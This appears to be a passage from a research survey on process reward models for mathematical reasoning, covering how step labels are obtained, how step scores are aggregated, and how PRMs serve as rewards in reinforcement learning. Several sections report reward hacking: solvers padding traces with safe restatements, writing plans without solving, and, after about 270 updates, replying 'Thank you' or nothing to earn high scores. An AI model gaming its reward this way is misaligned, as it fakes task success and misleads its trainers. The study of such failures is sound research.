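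I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The first term on the right is how uncertain the outcome is before the model reasons. The second grows as the model's error rate Pₑ rises from 0 to 50%. The third is how uncertain the outcome remains given every step label. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally likely at first, the model is wrong 10% of the time, and the step labels predict the outcome with 95% accuracy. The minimum is then about 1 − 0.47 − 0.29 = 0.24 bits.

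This guarantee is weak because the outcome is either right or wrong, so the first term, and therefore the minimum, can't exceed 1 bit. Finding the first error in a ten-step trace means choosing among eleven possibilities, including no error, which can take up to 3.5 bits. Reasoning that contained only the correct verdict on the final answer would satisfy the theorem without identifying a single step. The evidence that TIPS locates errors is therefore mainly the ProcessBench score.

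The third term helps explain where the method works less well. On traces of agents using tools, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average rate of finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent may fail because it never looked something up, even though every step it took was fine, so knowing the outcome helps less in judging the steps.

### A PRM trained without any answers

If the model already has most of the ability to judge steps, final answers might not be needed. Gadetsky and colleagues tested this by training a PRM on the PRM800K traces without the human labels or the gold answers. The training signal comes from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is also the PRM's starting point.

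They put a plus sign after each step before a proposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself. The score of the proposal is the sum of the log-probabilities that the language model gives these signs. Let pₜ⁺ be the probability of a plus after step t, given pluses on all the earlier steps, and pₜ⁻ = 1 − pₜ⁺ the probability of a minus. The score for a first error at step j is

S(j) = log pⱼ⁻ + Σₜ log pₜ⁺, where the sum covers the steps before j

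Suppose a trace has three steps and the probabilities of a plus are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. The four possible verdicts then have these probabilities:

- First error in step 1: 0.1
- First error in step 2: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- First error in step 3: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108
- No error: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.162

The score favours an error in step 2. On its own, this score is just a quick judgement made without a reference. Gadetsky and colleagues' new idea is to score about 13 traces together, one after another in the same prompt, so that the verdicts on earlier traces serve as examples for later ones. The PRM proposes verdicts for the whole batch, and reinforcement learning rewards it for combinations with a high joint score.

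Joint scoring can favor repetitive verdicts, because the language model also gives repetition a high score. A batch can score well just because every verdict is "first error in step 1" or every verdict is "no error". The researchers therefore subtract a penalty when more than about three quarters of the verdicts are of these two kinds.

The PRM averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same language model scoring one trace at a time. The gains were largest on the harder problems, and the score on Omni-MATH rose from 26.6 to 39.8. But the language model judged each trace without writing out any reasoning, and it might have done considerably better if it had reasoned first.

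The table puts the methods side by side. The base models differ in size and quality, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | Final answers used in training | Parameters | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels (Zhang and colleagues) | eight continuations for each step of 860,000 traces | 7 billion | 40.1 |
| Bag of prefixes (*The Weakest Link Tells It All*) | one for each of about 445,000 traces | 7 billion | 40.2 |
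| TIPS (Fan and colleagues) | one for each of 3,200 traces | 4 billion | 85.2 |
| Joint scoring (Gadetsky and colleagues) | none | 14 billion | 48 |

The method that used the most final answers scored lowest, and the highest-scoring method used very few. The number of answers seems to matter much less than what the model can work out by reading the steps.

### Giving the judge a worked solution

*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) gives the judge a complete reference solution, which many training datasets already include, rather than only the final answer. For each step of a trace, the judge identifies the related steps in the reference, then explains whether the step is correct and labels it. It does all of this in a single output.

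The matching has to be flexible because two solutions rarely divide the work the same way. A solver may combine two reference steps into one, or split one into several. About 20% of the steps the researchers labelled by hand needed comparison with more than one other step. The judge may also compare a step with the problem or with earlier steps of the trace, so it can accept a valid solution that differs from the reference.

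Rizvi and colleagues compared the judge's labels with their own on 56 MATH examples. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, 76.2% of the labels were right, almost the same as the 76.4% for Monte Carlo estimation, and the judge used 2.3 times fewer tokens. The judge seldom rejected sound steps but missed many faulty ones, while Monte Carlo estimation caught most faulty steps but also rejected many sound ones. These opposite errors suggest that combining the two methods could help, as it did for Zhang and colleagues.

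The PRMs trained on the judge's labels were very lenient. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the one based on Llama 3 8B accepted 91.6% of the error-free traces but found the first error in only 6.1% of the faulty ones. A smaller one based on Qwen2.5-3B found it in 16.0%. The PRMs trained on only about 40,500 traces, which may explain part of the weakness, but TIPS did far better with 3,200. A small judge apparently can't make much use of a final answer, which contains much less information than a worked solution.

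The method also depends on good reference solutions. In the version published in 2026, Rizvi and colleagues expect an error in a reference to affect only the steps that the judge matches with it, but they leave testing this to future work.

### A theorem about learning from outcomes

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares reinforcement learning under process supervision, which gives the learner a reward after every step, and outcome supervision, which gives it only the total reward at the end. The main theorem is that outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data, as a function of the number of steps, to learn an equally good solver.

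The theorem requires the data to cover what a good solver would do. Let d(s, a) be how often the good solver reaches situation s and takes step a there, and let μ(s, a) be how often this happens in the training data. The coverage condition limits the largest ratio

C = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

If C is 2, the good solver takes no step more than twice as often as that step occurs in the data. The central lemma shows that limiting the ratio for single steps is enough for outcome supervision, even though its reward belongs to a whole trace and the ratio for whole traces can be much larger. For example, if each of ten steps is twice as common in good solutions as in the data, a complete good solution could be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common.

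This helps most when different histories lead to the same situation, as when different moves in a board game reach the same position. For a language model, the situation is usually the whole text so far. The last situation and step then make up the complete trace, so the ratio for that step is the ratio for the whole trace. Covering every step is therefore as hard as covering every solution, with either kind of supervision.

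The theorem is also about getting a good solver rather than finding errors. A solver is good if its total reward is high, and different step rewards can add up to the same total. If a two-step trace has a total of 1, the reward could belong to either step. The learner can rank that trace above one with a total of 0 without identifying the step, but a PRM has to identify it correctly.

Jia and colleagues also prove that a solver's advantage function can serve as an optimal step reward for reinforcement learning. Here, the advantage is how much a step changes the chance of success:

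A(sₜ) = V(s₁ … sₜ) − V(s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

In the face-mask problem, the step claiming that there are two days in a day has an advantage of about 0 if the chance of reaching 12 is close to 1 both before and after it. The false claim then gets the same reward as a harmless remark. This may be fine for training a solver to get right answers, but it wouldn't help a pupil find the mistake.

### Proofs have no answer to match

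When the task is to prove a statement, every attempt ends with the conclusion already given in the problem, so comparing final answers provides no information. Monte Carlo estimation, the bag of prefixes and TIPS in its present form can't use such problems, and an outcome-conditioned judge is equivalent to a judge with no reference.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek, November 2025) replaces the answer check with a trained verifier. Experts first scored model-written proofs, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to those with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to those with a fatal flaw. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict the expert's score.

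Rewarding the verifier only for its score leaves the same gap as in TIPS, since it can give a bad proof the right score and still report a flaw that isn't there. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the problems the verifier lists are real and justify the score, and added that model's judgment to the verifier's reward.

The verifier then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. As the proofs got better, their errors became harder to find, so the team ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used further runs to check the problems it reported. A proof got a low score only if enough of these checks confirmed a problem. In the last rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced the experts' scores. Using a lot of computation on each problem, the finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition.

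## Using the student to choose answers and train solvers

A PRM scores each step, but choosing between two solutions or rewarding one usually requires a single number. The rule for combining the step scores can matter as much as the scores themselves.

Suppose a ten-step trace has one fatal error, in step 4. The student scores that step 0.1 and the other nine 0.95, since the later steps follow correctly from the wrong result. Another trace for the same problem has ten correct steps in an unfamiliar style, and the student scores each 0.85.

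| Rule | Trace with the fatal error | Sound trace |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean (tenth root of the product) | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Share of steps before the first score below 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Ranking the traces by their average step score or by their last step's score selects the wrong one. The average fails because one bad step out of ten can lower it by at most a tenth, however much of the solution depends on that step.

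How well the error stays hidden depends on how the steps after it are labeled. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* counts every prefix that contains an error as faulty, so a student trained on such labels might score steps 4 to 10 at 0.1 each. The average would then fall to about 0.36 and the last step's score to 0.1. Zheng and colleagues' prompt has no rule for steps after an error, and they also attribute their student's compressed scores to averaging.

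The minimum and the product have the opposite weakness, because wrongly rejecting a single step gives a good trace a low score. If a student independently rejects 5% of sound steps, it rejects at least one step in about 40% of flawless ten-step traces. This may be why the average slightly outperformed the minimum at choosing answers in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025). The researchers still used the minimum, reasoning that one error invalidates a proof.

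The product also penalises length. If every step scores 0.95, a five-step trace gets 0.77 and a twenty-step trace 0.36. Leaving out a necessary step can therefore raise a trace's score, unless the PRM notices the gap. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) tested this by deleting necessary steps from traces. In all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the deletions changed the winning trace more often under the product than under the geometric mean. The geometric mean was also the best or nearly the best of five rules in *Grounding the Score* (2026), which chose among eight solutions to problems with images. But the geometric mean dilutes errors in long traces, much as the average does. With thirty steps instead of ten, the trace with the fatal error would score 0.88 and beat the sound one.

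### Multiplying scores that already include the past

Zhang and colleagues found that the best rule for combining step scores into a score for the whole solution depends on where the PRM's labels came from. The product or the minimum worked best for PRMs trained on labels from a judge or from people, while the last step's score worked best for those trained on Monte Carlo labels.

Their reason is the difference between correctness and value. Scores for correctness can be combined, because a solution is correct only if all its steps are. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, give the exact condition for multiplying. Let h(t) be the chance that step t goes wrong, given that every earlier step was right. Then

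P(no step goes wrong) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

The steps don't have to be independent, but each score has to be a probability that assumes the earlier steps were right.

Monte Carlo scores don't meet this condition, because each one estimates the value of a prefix, which includes the earlier steps. On a hard problem, a flawless five-step solution might score 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 as the solver gets closer to the answer. The product is 0.06 and the minimum is 0.3, but both are low only because the problem looked hard at the start. The last score, 0.99, reflects the whole solution.

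The differences in practice are small. These are average accuracies over seven benchmarks when four of the PRMs in the study chose among eight solutions:

| PRM | Source of its labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo estimation | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo estimation | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | people | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
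| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and a judge, where they agreed | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B goes against the pattern, though only by 0.4 points.

A student of an outcome-conditioned judge may fall between the two groups, since its scores can depend partly on value. The more they depend on value, the weaker the case for multiplying them. Nobody seems to have compared the rules for such a student, but testing each rule on traces with human labels would be easy.

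### When the lowest score is on the last step

The lowest step score determines a response's score when step scores are combined by taking the minimum, and it usually has the most influence when they are multiplied. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked where the lowest score fell. In four open PRMs available in January 2025 (EurusPRM-Stage1, EurusPRM-Stage2, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B), it fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses. If it were equally likely to fall on any step of a ten-step trace, the figure would be 10%.

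The final step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs were often scoring a solution by its answer, as an ORM does. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to tuning PRMs for best-of-N selection. Monte Carlo labels could have the same effect without any tuning. A solver that has gone wrong may still recover until it commits to an answer, so the Monte Carlo value often drops to zero only at the last step.

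An outcome-conditioned judge might pass on a similar habit to the student. The judge can use the gold answer to check the last step more reliably than any other, so the student may learn to judge that step better than the rest. One could test this by counting how often the student rejects only the final step when people marked an earlier step as the first error.

### Why best-of-N rewards tolerance

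A best-of-N test checks only the chosen trace's final answer, so a PRM can do better by tolerating flawed steps.

Suppose a solver writes eight traces for the problem of maximising xy when x + y = 10. Three reach 25 through the bad symmetry argument, and five reach wrong answers through other mistakes. A PRM that accepts the symmetry argument picks one of the three, and its choice is marked correct. A stricter PRM rejects a step in all eight traces. If it scores them all about equally low, its choice is close to random and has the right answer only about three times in eight, so it does worse despite being better at finding errors.

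This would help to explain why PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels did best at choosing answers but worst on ProcessBench.

The contrast is even starker between two 72-billion-parameter models from the same developers, an ORM and a PRM. They looked nearly equivalent on best-of-N, where the ORM averaged 68.9% and the PRM 69.3% when choosing among eight solutions, but on ProcessBench the ORM scored 38.9 and the PRM 78.3.

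A step-level test penalizes a PRM for tolerating errors, because accepting a flawed trace counts as a miss even if the final answer is right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting a step-level score alongside final-answer accuracy for this reason. Best-of-N is still the right test for someone who only wants the answer, but it is a poor test of a PRM that is supposed to show a pupil which line is wrong.

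### Padding a solution with safe steps

Reinforcement learning puts much more pressure on a PRM than choosing among finished traces does, because the solver adapts during training to whatever the PRM scores highly.

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the easiest way to raise it is to write more steps. A restatement of the problem that scores 0.95 adds 0.95 to the reward and carries almost no risk. Averaging the scores reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. Twenty such restatements would raise the average score of the trace with the fatal error from 0.87 to 0.92. They would leave its minimum score unchanged and lower the product of its scores.

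The labelling prompt also affects whether the student penalises padding. A student that has learned to reject unnecessary steps will give a padded trace a lower average score, but one trained on labels that count every true remark as correct will not.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues observed the problem in a solver trained on an ordinary PRM's scores. The reward climbed quickly while the output became long and repetitive and accuracy fell. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) similarly found that solvers trained only on PRM scores could earn high rewards while their accuracy stayed low.

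One defence against padding is to reward each result only once. *StructReward* (2026) matches the results in a solution, in order, to those in a reference solution. A step that matches nothing earns zero, and no reference step can be matched twice, so padding doesn't increase the reward. The method needs reference intermediate results, which a gold answer doesn't provide.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

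*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) changed how the reward is shared among the steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step's *return* is the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, and training makes steps with high returns more likely.

They illustrate the failure with a nine-step solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps only plan the solution, and the other six carry it out with several mistakes. Their PRM, trained on the human labels of PRM800K, gives sound steps positive rewards and faulty steps negative ones. The planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps have negative returns. Training on this example therefore encourages planning and discourages solving. Solvers trained this way learned to write plans and never carry them out.

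The remedy is to let the worst step decide. If rₜ is the reward for step t of n, and w is the step with the lowest reward, the return becomes

G(t) = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

In the example, step 7 has the worst reward, −0.70. Steps 1 to 7 all get a return of −0.70 and the last two get 0, so planning no longer looks better than solving. Adding more safe steps also can't raise the minimum.

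To use this rule in existing software, Cheng and colleagues multiply each reward by a weight and then add up the results as usual:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/τ)

A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest reward, while a larger τ spreads it out. With τ = 1, the strongest discouragement in the example falls on step 5, which contains the first mistake.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. With summed rewards, training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the average was around 30%. With the minimum, the best version reached 48.3%, the same as training on gold answers alone. (Cheng and colleagues report 49.3% for the minimum, but the five scores in their table average 48.3%.)

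The minimum delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. After about 270 updates, the PRM's rewards kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply. The solver had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday", or nothing. A solution with no mathematics in it has no mathematical errors, so even its worst step scores well. The PRM processes text from left to right, so it can't detect that no more steps are coming.

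Adding gold answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from one small test, AMC23, where the score rose from 60% to 82.5%. The average on the other four rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%. The clearer benefit is that checking even a tenth of the answers with a program removes the incentive for replies like "Thank you".

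Summing step rewards can also work if no step earns a positive reward. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), which is at most zero, so adding a step can never raise the total. A solver trained on these rewards, without checking its answers, reached 77.8% on 500 competition problems, compared with 76.0% for the minimum-based method and 71.6% for an ordinary PRM. Training the paper's PRM did require gold answers, however. That training treats a trace as free of errors whenever its final answer is right, so a trace that reaches the right answer through flawed steps should still score well.

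### Credit for the sound part of a failed trace

A solution that goes wrong in step 9 usually contains more correct mathematics than one that goes wrong in step 2, so it seems fair to reward the correct part. Han and colleagues tested this idea with Cliff, which bases its rewards directly on the judge's verdicts, without a student.

A parameter λ sets how much credit the text before the first mistake gets, as a fraction of the credit for text in a successful trace. The method then subtracts the same amount from all the credits so that they average zero. Suppose half the traces for a problem succeed, all are equally long, and each failed trace goes wrong halfway through. Each token then gets the following credit:

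| Where the token is | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In a successful trace | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Before the first mistake in a failed trace | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| From the first mistake onwards | −1.25 | −1.5 |

At full credit, a sound sentence receives the same reward whether or not the solution succeeds. A solver that can't finish a problem can therefore still gain reward by writing more unobjectionable text before the difficult part. With λ = 0, each extra token before the mistake instead carries a small penalty.

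The results for a 4-billion-parameter solver on four mathematics benchmarks fit this explanation:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 61.68% | 1,279 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 65.66% | 1,506 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 64.67% | 1,481 |
| Cliff, λ = 1 | 63.98% | 1,959 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 made the solutions less accurate and 30% longer. Training with full credit still worked better than training on final answers alone, so locating the mistake helped even with a poor incentive. Half credit didn't lengthen the solutions, which suggests that they grow longer only when the credit is large.

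Han and colleagues also treat any trace that reaches the length limit as wrong from its first word. Otherwise a solver could get credit for the whole trace by rambling until the limit without making a mistake.

### Which student each use needs

Whether the gold answer is available when the student is used determines what its input can contain.

| Use | Gold answer available? | What the student should read |
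|---|---|---|
| Grading solutions to a benchmark | yes | problem, gold answer and whole trace |
| Training a solver on solved problems | yes | problem, gold answer and whole trace |
| Training a solver on unsolved problems | no | problem and whole trace |
| Choosing among finished answers to a new question | no | problem and whole trace |
| Guiding a solver while it writes | no | problem and the steps so far |

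The student of Zheng and colleagues takes the gold answer as input, so it suits the first two uses. When grading a benchmark, the position of the first error is worth reporting alongside the average, because the average can hide a fatal mistake. When training a solver, the student could label the steps of traces whose final answers a program has already accepted, as GPT-4.1 mini does for Liu and colleagues. People or an unrelated judge should then test the solver, because *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that reusing the family of judges that supplied the reward makes the test circular.

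The other three uses need a student whose input never included the gold answer, though a judge that had the answer can still produce the student's training labels. Gadetsky and colleagues used a PRM trained without any gold answers as the reward for a solver.

A score that leans towards value may even be an advantage when guiding a solver. Zhang and colleagues had a solver propose eight versions of each step and kept the one their 72-billion-parameter PRM scored highest. Average accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% when the ORM chose among eight finished solutions. They suggest that value models suit this kind of search better because a correct step may still not lead to the right answer.

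A student is useful for choosing among finished answers only if it beats a majority vote, which requires no further model calls. Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PRM beat the vote when the solver also had 7 billion parameters (67.6% against 66.2%), but not when the solver had 72 billion (69.9% against 70.2%). A small student may not be able to supervise a much stronger solver.

Ding and colleagues combined voting with scoring by giving each trace a vote equal to its lowest step score and choosing the answer with the largest total. If three traces answer 25 with lowest scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and one trace answers 50 with a lowest score of 0.9, the method chooses 25 because its total is 1.6. This was more accurate than taking the answer from the trace with the highest lowest score, probably because one overrated trace can't decide the answer alone.
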